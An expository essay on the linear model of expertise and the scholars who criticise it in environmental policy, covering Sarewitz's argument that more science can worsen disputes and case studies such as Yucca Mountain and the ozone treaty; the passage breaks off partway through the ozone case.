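# The linear model of expertise and its critics in environmental policy

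## What is the linear model of expertise, and where did it come from?

The linear model of expertise is an assumption about the advice scientists give to governments: that science comes first, that policy follows from it, and that more certain science yields better and less disputed policy. Much of the argument about the model has been in environmental policy, where officials depend on specialists to tell them what is in the air or water and what harm it does.

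A dispute over air pollution in the United States in the late 1990s illustrates the assumption. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to introduce rules on very fine airborne particles, and the members of Congress who opposed the rules called for more research. In his 2000 essay *Science and Environmental Policy*, Sarewitz argued that this demand was partly a tactic for delaying regulation without looking obstructive, but that it also expressed a sincere belief that research would eventually supply enough knowledge to settle the matter rationally. Sarewitz, a geologist who had spent four years working for the chairman of the House science committee, saw the same belief in research budgets. Spending on the federal climate research programme, then $1.8 billion a year, was justified by the guidance the research would give to policymakers. Programmes on acid rain, nuclear waste and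 endangered species had similar rationales.

### The claims inside the model

Three claims make up the model, and a person can hold one of them without the others:

- Science happens before politics and apart from it. Researchers establish how things stand, and elected officials then decide what to do.
- Agreement about the facts brings agreement about action.
- Uncertainty is therefore what keeps a dispute going, and reducing it is the way to end the dispute.

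The model depends mostly on its claim about agreement, which Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, put at the centre of his account in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, summarises Pielke's version as the idea that consensus on facts can or must drive political agreement. He finds this idea in calls to "follow the science" on vaccine mandates or on banning fossil-fuel vehicles. Science is highly relevant to both decisions, but it does not determine how much compulsion a free society should accept.

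The linear model rests on the fact-value distinction, the philosophical principle that statements about how things are differ in kind from statements about how they ought to be, so facts alone cannot determine what to do. A study can show that a pollutant shortens lives by a month on average, but deciding whether that justifies closing a power station also requires a value judgement. People who hold the linear model go further by assigning the facts to one group of people and the values to another, and by having the two groups work in sequence. A critic can accept the fact-value distinction and still reject both of these steps.

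Many of the critics work in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how scientific knowledge and technology are made and used in society. One approach in the field, constructivism, explains accepted scientific facts partly by the social practices that produce them. Some natural scientists have taken this as a denial that science describes anything real, and the resulting dispute became known as the science wars. Sarewitz thought both sides could be right, and gave plate tectonics as an example. Cold War spending produced the seafloor maps and seismic stations that led geologists to the theory, so politics influenced which facts people came to know, although it has no effect on whether the plates move.

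### The model as a flowchart

Sarewitz drew what he called the traditional model, or "physics view", as a chart. It starts when someone identifies a problem. Scientists form a conceptual model of the physical and biochemical processes behind it, gather and analyse data on the natural and human contributions, and build a quantitative model that makes predictions. Politics appears only after this, when regional perspectives enter alongside cost-benefit analysis and aesthetic viewpoints. Policymakers weigh all the factors, and the chart ends in a "sustainable solution".

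For fine particles, the sequence would run roughly as follows. Researchers work out how the particles form, travel and lodge in the lungs. They measure how much comes from engines and power stations and how much from dust and wildfires. They predict how many deaths each possible limit would prevent. Legislators from coal-mining districts and smoggy cities then start from agreed estimates and bargain about costs.

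In this scheme, people debate values only after the prediction is ready. But choosing what to predict already involves values, since a forecast of deaths serves different concerns from a forecast of asthma attacks or hazy views. The scheme also assumes that politicians will receive a single prediction. Sarewitz drew the chart to dispute it, mainly because research on complicated environmental problems produces many valid accounts at once, which he called an "excess of objectivity."

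### Where the model came from

Scholars pieced together the linear model of expertise in retrospect from older ideas. The earlier writers they name as its sources each supplied a part, but none set out to found the model.

Accounts of the linear model usually start with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. President Roosevelt asked him in November 1944 how the government could aid research in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that basic research is "scientific capital", the stock on which new medicines, weapons and industries draw. He thought universities and research institutes were best placed to build it up because they were under the least pressure for immediate results. He proposed a federal agency that would fund the work but leave its direction, staffing and methods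 to those institutions. The agency would answer to the president and, through him, to Congress. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, on a somewhat different plan. Jasanoff, in *Judgment Under Siege*, describes Bush's vision as a new social contract between science and the state.

Bush wrote about how to fund research, and most people connect him with a different model, the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and finally to products. Its critics have mostly been economists and historians. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1986 that innovation more often begins with a design and a market, and that engineers turn to research when they get stuck. The historian Benoît Godin later found only a rudiment of the sequence in Bush's text. The linear model of expertise is about advice, and its end product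 is a decision. Pielke used "linear model" for both ideas. Silke Beck used the full phrase "linear model of expertise" in the title of a 2011 article on the IPCC, the UN's climate assessment body, but criticism of the idea began well before it had that name.

Both models do treat science as a self-governing activity that comes first and then benefits everyone else. Bush's own version was more modest, since he wrote that science can serve the national welfare only "as a member of a team".

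Don K. Price, a political scientist, applied the picture to the theory of government in *The Scientific Estate* (1965). According to David Guston, Price wanted to reconcile a free but accountable science with representative democracy by borrowing the medieval system of estates. Price placed four groups along a "spectrum from truth to power": scientists, professionals such as engineers and doctors, administrators, and politicians. Groups closer to truth may claim more self-government, while those closer to power must answer more to voters. The linear model keeps scientists and politicians but leaves out the professionals and administrators, whose job in Price's scheme was to carry knowledge towards decisions.

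The slogan "speaking truth to power" has a separate origin in the American Friends Service Committee's *Speak Truth to Power*, a 1955 Quaker pamphlet against reliance on military force in the Cold War. Its drafters said they took the title from a charge given to eighteenth-century Quakers. By truth they meant that love endures and hatred destroys, which they called a religious perception and a belief "that stands outside of history". They were not referring to scientific evidence. The print run was 25,000 copies, and Ingle (1985), in a retrospective also titled *Speak Truth to Power*, judged the pamphlet's immediate influence minimal.

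The phrase "speaking truth to power" reached students of government through *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) by Wildavsky, the founder of Berkeley's school of public policy. The linear model is hard to find in the book, though the title could suggest experts instructing politicians. Wildavsky saw policy analysis as a craft, and as political from start to finish. B. Guy Peters sets out the book's main positions in his introduction to a reissue under its other title, *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018): policies ease problems but seldom solve them; large interventions change their surroundings so much that they create the need for further policies; citizens should do analysis of their own; and the truth that an analyst owes to power is mostly scepticism, addressed to politicians and interest groups who are sure that they have the solution. Wildavsky himself wrote that political rationality,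 by which he meant the ability to mobilise support and to go on making decisions, matters at least as much as economic growth.

The linear model is easier to find among the policy analysts of the generation before. Hoppe (1999), in *Policy analysis, science and politics*, traces how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations created a demand for analysts and how universities built schools to train them. Some analysts believed that decisions would improve if officials used techniques such as cost-benefit analysis and programme budgeting. Others hoped to discover causal laws of social behaviour and use them to predict the effects of policies. Both groups claimed to know better than working politicians. Their critics answered that the techniques brought in political assumptions disguised as technicalities, and that any such laws would have to govern policymakers too.

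In American environmental regulation the separation of science from politics took its official form in 1983. Congress had asked for a study amid complaints that political aims were colouring the agencies' estimates of risk, above all the risk of cancer from chemicals. A committee of the US National Research Council replied with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book after its cover. The committee divided the work in two. Risk assessment has four parts:

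1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the harm vary with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people meet, and which people?
4. Risk characterisation: putting the other three together, how large is the risk?

Risk management is the choice of what to do about it, and there costs, law, engineering and politics come in.

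The committee was more careful than its reputation suggests, though its scheme resembles Sarewitz's chart with new labels. It asked agencies to keep the two activities distinct in their thinking and documents, but advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It also acknowledged that assessors have to make choices where the science is inconclusive. To estimate a cancer risk for people from tumours in heavily dosed rats, for instance, someone has to choose a curve for extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Several curves may fit the data but give very different estimates. The committee called such choices risk assessment policy, openly placing some policy within the scientific half, and wanted agencies to write general guidelines for them.

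Bush, Price, Wildavsky and the Red Book committee all wanted some distance between knowledge and power, but none of them promised that agreed facts would end political disputes. The analysts Hoppe describes made that promise, as did agencies explaining what their research budgets were for.

### Early alternatives

Well before the term "linear model of expertise" existed, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had criticized the ideas behind it. In an essay of the 1960s he distinguished three ways in which experts and politicians can relate to each other. In the decisionist model, which he associated with the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the ends by an act of will that no argument can finally justify, and experts supply efficient means. In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires, and politicians decide only what the experts' knowledge leaves open.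 Habermas preferred a pragmatist model, which drew on the American philosopher John Dewey and in which experts and politicians question each other in view of the public. People's wants change as they learn what is technically possible, and those wants in turn affect which possibilities are worth investigating.

The linear model combines the decisionist division of labour, in which scientists establish the facts and politicians choose the values, with the technocratic hope that the facts will leave little to decide. These two ideas conflict, because if ends are a matter of free political choice, agreement on the facts gives no reason to expect agreement on the policy.

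In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described the usual assumption that a public issue splits neatly into a scientific part and a political part. He called this assumption oversimplified because ends and means are hardly separable. He was mainly interested in questions that fit neither part, which he called trans-scientific. These are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

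Weinberg's best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then considered acceptable, raises the rate by 0.5 per cent. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to detect such a small increase at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 60 per cent confidence, the number falls to 195 million. He added that no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is completely harmless.

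Reactor accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the failure rates of components along a chain of events, which gives figures like one in ten million per reactor per year. But they cannot show that they have thought of every way a reactor could fail, and testing the estimate directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with one accident expected on average at the estimated rate.

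Weinberg's category is loose. In the mouse and reactor cases, an answer exists but would cost too much to get. He also included predictions of what a particular person will do, where he thought the subject too variable for the methods of natural science, and questions about which research deserves priority, which are value judgements. A letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published the paper, complained that he was mixing questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters in practice because calling for more research is reasonable when science cannot answer a question yet, but means waiting forever when it never can.

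Weinberg's recommendations were closer to the linear model than his diagnosis might suggest, because they kept the sequence from science to politics and added a step in between. He wanted experts to exhaust the scientific questions first, then argue over the trans-scientific ones in formal hearings with opposing sides and cross-examination, and leave the rest to politics. In the dispute over supersonic airliners, he thought the link between extra sunlight and skin cancer was settled science, while the effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific and might benefit from a hearing. Whether to build the aircraft at all was a question for politicians.

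### The case for the model

One argument for the linear model is that it keeps decisions about acceptable risk accountable to voters. If a toxicologist makes that decision in a report, voters cannot dismiss the person responsible, as they could a minister. Separating assessment from management is meant to leave the decision to someone who has to defend it in public. Accountability was Price's concern, and it is why Bush made his agency answer to the president and Congress while leaving the laboratories alone.

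A second argument for separating science from politics is that it protects each from the other. Researchers who report their findings before the bargaining starts are harder to pressure, and a minister who wants a different number has to ask for it openly. The separation also gives outsiders a standard for catching scientists who present their own preferences as results. Complaints of this kind led to the Red Book, and they make sense only to someone who distinguishes assessment from politics.

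Science can also give political opponents a common reference point. Hoppe observes that scientific advisers behave like any other interested party in studies of political controversies, yet science has kept its authority. His explanation is that politicians and citizens who no longer share an ideology still need "some sort of compass", and that scientific debate gives them a minimum of order, even if the appeal to science is often more rhetoric than substance. Opponents who accept the same measurements can at least find out what they disagree about. Weinberg would have agreed up to a point, because he thought scientific procedures settle truly scientific questions better than courtroom procedures do.

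These are good arguments for keeping some distance between experts and politicians, but much weaker ones for expecting that distance, combined with more research, to bring agreement. A legislature could adopt the Red Book's division in full, and its members could still disagree just as bitterly about what to do.

### Why scholars call it undead

The STS scholar Darrin Durant has called the linear model "undead" because it persists despite repeated criticism. Kamilla Karhunmaa, who studies climate and energy policy, has suggested that practitioners still use it as a foil when they explain why the public should take part, and that experts fall back on it to justify their role. Karhunmaa also suggests that it persists in the way institutions separate the work of experts from that of everyone else, even in exercises that their organisers describe as participatory.

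Britain's first national climate change risk assessment, in 2012, is an example. It involved a wide range of government departments, agencies and outside groups. According to people closely involved, the conclusions appear to have been heavily edited to fit departmental policy. The minister then introduced the result as "a world class independent research exercise". The document's authority rested on this claim of independence, even though interested parties had helped shape it.

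The old slogan of "speaking truth to power" also survives. A policy researcher writing on a University of Edinburgh blog finds that many scientists still see their job as producing the best evidence and criticising policymakers who fail to use it. He warns that this can backfire if the scientists have not first earned some trust.

Other scholars have asked why officials want evidence. Carol Weiss pointed out in 1979 that governments sometimes act on research findings, but also use research to support decisions they have already made or to show that they followed a proper process. David Collingridge and Colin Reeve proposed a related but bleaker theory in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986). They argued that when the parties already agree on a policy, hardly anyone examines the research behind it, and dissenting experts are ignored. When the parties disagree, each side finds its own experts and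 attacks the other side's findings, so the technical argument grows and the underlying conflict of values goes undiscussed. This is surely too cynical as a description of all policymaking, since officials do sometimes change course because of what they learn. But the theory is still a problem for the linear model and for many of the participatory schemes now proposed to replace it, because both assume that policymakers want evidence mainly for the information in it.

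## How can more science make an environmental dispute worse?

Collingridge and Reeve had argued that when the parties to a dispute disagree, each side finds its own experts. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, tried to explain why each side finds them so easily. His answer was that scientists do their job well, and in doing so produce enough sound knowledge to supply everyone. The argument has three premises:

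1. Nature is complicated enough to yield many bodies of valid fact, from which people with different aims can each assemble a sound case.
2. Scientists study nature through separate disciplines, and a discipline tends to bring certain values with it.
3. Much of what people call scientific uncertainty is a lack of coherence between these competing understandings, and political conflict amplifies it.

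Daniel Sarewitz's 2004 paper "How science makes environmental controversies worse" concludes that when people disagree about values, more research mostly gives them more to argue with, and that politics has to deal with the values before science can help much.

Sarewitz assumed that science discovers real facts about the world, because he wanted an argument that politicians and working scientists could accept without changing their view of reality. His argument therefore does not depend on constructivism, and defending the objectivity of science does not rebut it.

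### An excess of objectivity

In his 2000 essay, Sarewitz illustrated the excess of objectivity with two findings about carbon, neither of which came from lobbyists. Energy statistics showed that the United States produced 24 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which suggests that it has a duty to cut its emissions. A study of the carbon cycle indicated that the country's young forests might absorb more carbon than its industry and transport emitted, which suggests that it has no such duty.

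Sarewitz argued that considering all the facts together would not settle a dispute, because there is no way to add them up. Climate change is a problem of energy, farming, public health and poverty, among other things, and someone has to decide which of these to look at. A climate modeller who wants to reduce storm damage may look at emissions, but researchers on natural hazards found that losses were rising mainly because of economic growth and building in exposed places. The two groups had so little contact that they used "mitigation" in opposite senses. The modellers meant cutting emissions, and the hazards researchers meant protecting people from the effects.

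In the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, experts on each side favour different kinds of study. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, an essay by a philosopher of science in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that experts who favour the crops cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have weak methods. Experts who oppose the crops cite controlled experiments, which are rigorous but may be a poor guide to what an ordinary farmer will get. Each group can defend its preference on respectable scientific grounds.

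Research can remove claims from a dispute as well as add them. The claim about American forests rested on a single study from 1998, and later measurements could confirm it or rule it out. Sarewitz writes mostly about research adding facts and much less about research eliminating them.

### Disciplines as carriers of values

Sarewitz also thought that the way scientists are trained to see nature may be causally connected to what they value, though he left open which causes which. One of his main examples was an experiment on sound in the ocean.

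Sound travels faster in warmer water, so the time a pulse takes to get from California to Hawaii reveals the average temperature along the way. In the late 1970s, a group led by the oceanographers Walter Munk and Carl Wunsch realised that they could use this to find out whether the oceans were warming. The project became Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate (ATOC). *Ciencia y política pública* (2024), the Spanish translation of a 2004 article by Oreskes, a historian of science, recounts its history. The oceanographers applied for a permit that allowed for some effect, however slight, on possibly several hundred thousand marine animals. Louis Herman, director of a marine mammal laboratory in Honolulu, pointed out that the signal was in the same frequency band as humpback whale song. Environmental groups sued in 1994, and a settlement 18 months later set up a research programme on the animals.

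In 2000 the US National Research Council reviewed the results. The researchers had found no statistically significant effect, but the council could not tell whether the sound was harmless or there were too few data to detect harm. According to Sarewitz, the oceanographers took the report as permission to go ahead and the biologists as vindication. He thought the two positions could not be reconciled because the groups were addressing different problems.

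Oreskes draws a different lesson from the same events by asking what each group was expert in. Oceanographers were qualified to judge whether the experiment would give useful information about the climate, and whale biologists were qualified to judge whether it would harm whales, so the two disciplines' views on harm were not equally good. No discipline could determine how much risk to whales was worth taking for better temperature measurements. Oreskes also gives reasons for the opposition that had little to do with anyone's training. Most environmentalists already believed that the planet was warming, so they had little to gain from the measurement, and they distrusted the US Navy, whose submarine-tracking network the project used.

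The other main example is a paper that Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley, and his student David Quist published in *Nature* in 2001. They reported that genes from GM maize had got into native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the GM crop, and had inserted themselves at several unpredictable places in the genome. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops at the University of Georgia, dismissed the whole paper. It relied on the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying traces of DNA that his own laboratory used only as a first screen. Allison Snow of Ohio State University, who studies how crop genes spread to wild relatives, agreed that the evidence about insertion was poor but thought the evidence that the genes were present was good. Sarewitz attributed their disagreement to what they studied, since Parrott worked on the gene and Snow on whole populations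 of plants.

That is plausible, but Parrott and Snow agreed on half of the paper. They disagreed over whether the engineered genes were there. Parrott named two tests that could have settled this, one of which was spraying the plants with herbicide, and reckoned they would have taken a couple more weeks. More science seems a fairly good remedy for that disagreement, even if it would not have settled what to do about GM maize.

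One of Sarewitz's footnotes cites better evidence for a link between discipline and values. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found in 1993 that scientists' perceptions of the risk from nuclear waste varied with their discipline. But there are many exceptions. The philosopher who wrote the essay in Issues in Science and Technology sat on the board of an Indiana food cooperative whose members included ecologists and molecular biologists. Many of these biologists saw genetic modification as a way to grow more food with fewer chemicals, while other members wanted to ban it from the shelves.

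### Uncertainty and political stakes

While serving on a National Research Council panel on climate between 2001 and 2003, Sarewitz discovered how attached scientific institutions are to the idea that research reduces uncertainty. The panel's draft warned that further research was not guaranteed to reduce the uncertainty in climate projections soon. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the passage was removed. The final version did not discuss uncertainty, and its title no longer included the word.

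Sarewitz's most detailed case, which draws on an account by Daniel Metlay, is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy planned to bury the country's most radioactive waste. Water moving through the rock could corrode the containers and carry their contents away, so hydrologists estimated how many millimetres of water pass through each year. Early field studies suggested 4 to 10 mm. Further work lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 mm, where it stayed for more than a decade. At that rate the site was dry enough to meet the government's safety standard. Then critics pushed the department into digging a tunnel to the level of the planned repository. Some 300 metres down, researchers found isotopes from the atmospheric bomb tests of the early Cold War, so some water had made the journey in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts now gave a 95 per cent range of 1 to 30 mm.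 Attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results, and after 20 years of research the uncertainty seemed only to have increased. Metlay thought that scientists in the department's laboratories had little incentive to question a low figure and probably did not notice this influence on their judgement.

Flint, Flint and colleagues, hydrologists who worked on the project, give a rather different history in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*. They trace the low figures partly to a theory. In the first detailed model, from 1983, about 6 mm of water a year entered the mountain and ran down through cracks in the rock. In a model published in 1984, most of the water flowed sideways above the repository and only 0.5 mm a year passed through it. Modellers then assumed that cracks carry water only when the rock around them is saturated.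 Because the rock was not saturated, they inferred that very little water could be coming through.

Signs that this was wrong appeared before the tunnel was dug. Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2014) report in *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* that the first safety assessment used present-day values of 0.1 and 0.5 mm. By 1991 there was enough evidence of flow through cracks for the assessors to run a second model that allowed for it. Researchers were reporting bomb-test isotopes from boreholes by 1993, two years before work on the tunnel began. Flint and colleagues add that borehole temperatures and pockets of trapped water both pointed to 5 to 10 mm a year. Bodvarsson (2003) gave an average of about 5 mm in *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain*.

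This account comes from the project's own scientists, and a mistaken theory does not rule out the institutional pressure that Metlay suspected. But it changes what the case shows, because the narrow range was wrong and the wide one contained the value on which several methods later agreed, which was close to the hydrologists' original estimate. Although the stated uncertainty grew from a tenfold range to a thirtyfold one, people knew more about the mountain in 2003 than they had when they were sure of the narrow range.

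In 1985 seismologists at the US Geological Survey estimated a 95 per cent probability that a mid-sized earthquake would strike the Parkfield section of California's San Andreas fault by 1993. They based the estimate on the intervals between earlier earthquakes there. The earthquake did not come until September 2004. Later studies found that the seismologists had not analysed the data thoroughly enough or understood the fault well enough, although a single miss is also consistent with a 95 per cent forecast. In his 2004 article, Sarewitz took the 95 per cent as a measure of the seismologists' confidence. He thought they could be so confident because few people live near Parkfield, and that a forecast for San Francisco would have attracted more scrutiny and more doubt.

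He generalised this, claiming that certainty falls as political stakes rise because more disciplines, agencies and interest groups examine the question, and each brings new reasons for doubt. He thought estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide followed the same pattern.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The San Francisco forecast is imaginary. At Yucca Mountain, the stakes were already high during the decade when the department was confident of its low figure, and the difference afterward was that outsiders had the means to check it. Sarewitz himself notes that Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne had suggested the opposite, that scientists feel freer to admit uncertainty when their work has less to do with policy. Both probably happen. An agency defending a project will sound certain and its opponents will not, so the number of independent people checking a figure may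 matter more than the stakes.

### Why some disputes become scientized

Scientization means conducting a dispute about values or interests as if it were a dispute about scientific facts. Sarewitz contrasted this with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on the result in Florida. The state's certified count put George W. Bush 537 votes ahead of Al Gore out of almost six million. It left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show either no choice for president or more than one. The Supreme Court overturned a ruling that would have allowed more recounts, and the country had a winner after 36 days.

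Sarewitz asked what would have happened if the parties had handed the 2000 Florida presidential vote count to scientists. Statisticians would have had to estimate the voting machines' error rates, and psychologists would have had to study how confusing ballot layouts misled people. Although counting is simple addition, they would all still have needed a rule for what counts as a vote, and the choice of rule could decide the winner. The *Miami Herald* later sponsored an unofficial recount of the rejected ballots and found that either Bush or Gore could have won, depending on the criteria. Sarewitz concluded that the political and legal route was faster and more legitimate than a technical one could have been.

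This analogy compares a real court with an imaginary committee. After an election, someone must also take office by a set date, whereas a government can leave a pollutant unregulated for decades. A court ruling can decide who becomes president, but it can't affect whether water gets into a waste repository.

Sarewitz then offered some possible reasons why one dispute becomes scientized and another does not. Scientization is more likely when:

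- people on either side believe that scientific knowledge will help their cause;
- people on either side believe that scientific uncertainty will help it;
- scientists have taken part in framing the issue;
- the available policies are too few or too unattractive to win broad support.

It is less likely when:

- the parties have stated their values clearly from the start;
- most people think science is the wrong way to decide between those values;
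- there are accepted procedures for settling conflicts of values;
- the available policies are varied and attractive enough to win broad support.

He did not test these conditions, and some of them come close to describing scientization rather than explaining it. For example, if most people think science is the wrong way to decide an issue, we would already expect them not to use it for that.

The trade dispute over GM food shows what he was worried about. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict GM food imports only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. In many European countries, a majority of people told pollsters that they would not buy GM food even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. Their other concerns included the motives of multinational companies and the future of European farming. When the argument is confined to risk, these concerns are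 excluded, but the rules still protect free trade, as they were designed to, without anyone having to defend it openly.

### Does science cause the conflict?

The excess of objectivity explains why science so often fails to end a dispute, but Sarewitz needs a further argument to show that science makes the dispute worse. He does not always distinguish the two claims. In his 2000 essay, he wrote that opposing experts in effect cancel each other out, so the stronger interests prevail as they would have without any science. If so, the research was useless but did not make the dispute worse. A page later, he wrote that more research may inflame the debate.

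Sarewitz does suggest ways in which more research could do harm. Research turns up new facts and options, which give people more to disagree about. A technical argument lets politicians avoid talking about values, which he thought they prefer because openly discussing values reveals what is at stake. It also lets them put off a decision until the next round of results. Research also costs money, and Sarewitz noted that the US government was spending about four times as much on basic climate research as on research into renewable energy.

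These mechanisms are believable, especially the one about delay, but Sarewitz does not compare these disputes with similar ones that involved less research. He observes that research and controversy have grown together, but governments commission research on subjects that people are already fighting about, so the two would grow together even if the research had a mildly calming effect. Yucca Mountain also gives his argument little support. In 2002 Congress and President Bush allowed the Department of Energy to apply for a licence to build the repository, although uncertainty about the site had risen. Sarewitz attributed this to Republican control of the government. If so, research on the site's hydrology neither settled the decision nor delayed it.

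He supports his preference for politics by listing decisions that governments made out of conviction, without scientific proof of the consequences. The first wave of American environmental laws is a good example, since Congress passed them when much less was known about the environment. He also lists the invasion of Iraq, which is an awkward choice because the invading governments relied heavily on factual claims about weapons that were false.

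Sarewitz says that when cause and effect are not simple or well established, all uses of facts are selective. He adds in a footnote that he doesn't mean to excuse deliberate manipulation or deny that some research is bad, but he thinks eliminating both would make little difference to the disputes he describes. He gives no test for telling an honest selection from a dishonest one. Without one, anyone who cherry-picks evidence can claim to be looking at nature from a different perspective.

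The cases suggest one way to tell cherry-picking from a legitimate choice of facts. The oceanographers and the whale biologists mostly selected different facts because they were asking different questions. A person who cites three studies and ignores thirty better ones on the same question is cherry-picking, and other specialists can point that out without resolving any disagreement about values. Oreskes also suggests asking whether a sponsor wanted a particular result and the researchers knew what it was, as with the tobacco industry's studies of second-hand smoke. Both checks are compatible with Sarewitz's framework, but they limit it to disputes where the facts are truly unsettled or concern different things, and people will disagree about which disputes those are.

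### The "quiet period"

Sarewitz ended by proposing a "quiet period" for scientific debate, an idea he admitted might look frivolous. It would be imposed, formally or informally, once an environmental controversy had become public and gridlocked, and people would use the time to argue openly about values in democratic forums. Anyone who made a scientific claim there, scientist or not, would have to state the values and private interests that bear on it. Politicians who chose to do nothing could no longer say they were waiting for scientific results, and would have to defend inaction as their own preference. After goals were agreed on, scientists would help by monitoring whether the policies worked.

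The disclosure rule is hard to square with Sarewitz's view of disciplines. If a geneticist's training has shaped what she thinks matters, she may not know it, and may honestly declare that she has no values to report. People also need some facts before they can say what they want. They can't weigh the dangers of a warmer climate against the cost of avoiding them without a rough idea of both. Sarewitz allowed that some disputes exist only because scientists discovered the problem, and that science would stay in the background during the quiet period, but he did not say how much of it people could use.

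Eva Lövbrand and Gunilla Öberg, two Swedish environmental researchers, agreed that the linear model was outdated but raised a deeper objection to Sarewitz's proposed quiet period. In *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"* (2005), they argued that it redraws the boundary between establishing facts and disputing values, on which the linear model rests. Sarewitz had shown that values run all through scientific work, but then proposed to deal with them separately. Lövbrand and Öberg wanted scientists and the people who use their advice to discuss openly how provisional that advice is and how far it depends on its social setting. This would require natural scientists and STS scholars to understand each other much better than they did.

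In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) noted that STS scholars had long ago rejected the idea that better public understanding of science leads to better decisions, and they saw no reason to expect more from scientists' understanding of STS. Most natural scientists, they argued, would have neither the time nor the incentive to learn it, and might not like what they learned. In their view, action on a contentious issue comes when one side gains enough power to impose its agenda, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict. Neither requires the parties to share a philosophy of knowledge. The quiet period was meant to be practical because it works with what most people already believe about facts and values.

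The reply is strong on practice, but it does not answer the logical objection. In his 2000 essay, Sarewitz had described his approach as turning the linear model on its head, which is accurate, because politics now comes before science but there are still two stages. The reply also raises a problem for the quiet period. If action depends on power or on a bargain, making people declare their values will help only when it lets them see a possible bargain. It could just as easily make a bargain less likely, since people who have taken a public stand on principle often find it harder to compromise.

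## Does the record show that more evidence settles disputes?

According to the linear model, it takes sufficiently certain science to make governments act on a contentious issue, whereas Sarewitz and Pielke argue that it takes power or a bargain. Past environmental disputes allow a rough test of both views, provided that we separate three outcomes: agreement on the facts, agreement on a policy, and government action. Each can happen without the others. A party with a small majority can pass a law its opponents detest, and two people can accept the same temperature record and want opposite policies.

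### Ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and committed to halving their use of CFCs. In outline, this looks like an example of the linear model.

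However, the proof came after the treaty. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee what the negotiators knew at the time. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. But this "ozone hole" did not fit the models, and most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

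Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while an expedition was still taking measurements in Antarctica. When the EPA proposed a rule to carry out the treaty that December, it assumed that CFCs had not caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988, an international review of all the data established that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere, and that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the losses there and over Antarctica.

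In *Policy for science for policy*, Pielke and Betsill (1997) trace American action on CFCs to a law Congress passed ten years before the Montreal Protocol. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. Congress had therefore set a low standard of evidence in advance. In October 1980, in the last months of the Carter administration, the EPA said that CFCs were dangerous and called for a freeze on production.

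The Reagan administration did not want to follow up the EPA's 1980 notice on CFCs. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the threat from CFCs was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought, which helped the members of Congress who were trying to delete the requirement to regulate. They failed, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA for not acting. Agency staff had considered withdrawing the notice, but a court could have reviewed the withdrawal and asked for evidence that CFCs were safe, which nobody had. Under this law, uncertainty helped the people who wanted regulation, although it usually helps those who want to wait. The EPA settled in December 1985 and agreed, among other things, to support the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty that preceded Montreal. A new EPA administrator had agreed to negotiate before the British paper on the ozone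 hole appeared.

Pielke and Betsill's explanation fits the United States better than any other country. European governments had no such law, and chemical companies in several of their countries opposed controls, yet they signed too. Pielke and Betsill also claim only that the US administration would plausibly have stayed out otherwise.

Substitutes for CFCs made agreement easier, though accounts differ on how. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, had identified the leading replacement by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The case for action could then rest less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefit. Benedick says instead that the treaty set targets beyond the best technology available, and that companies raced to find alternatives once they knew the CFC market would shrink. These accounts are compatible, since a company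 can know how to make a chemical for years without a reason to build the factory. An American coalition of about 500 producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations began.

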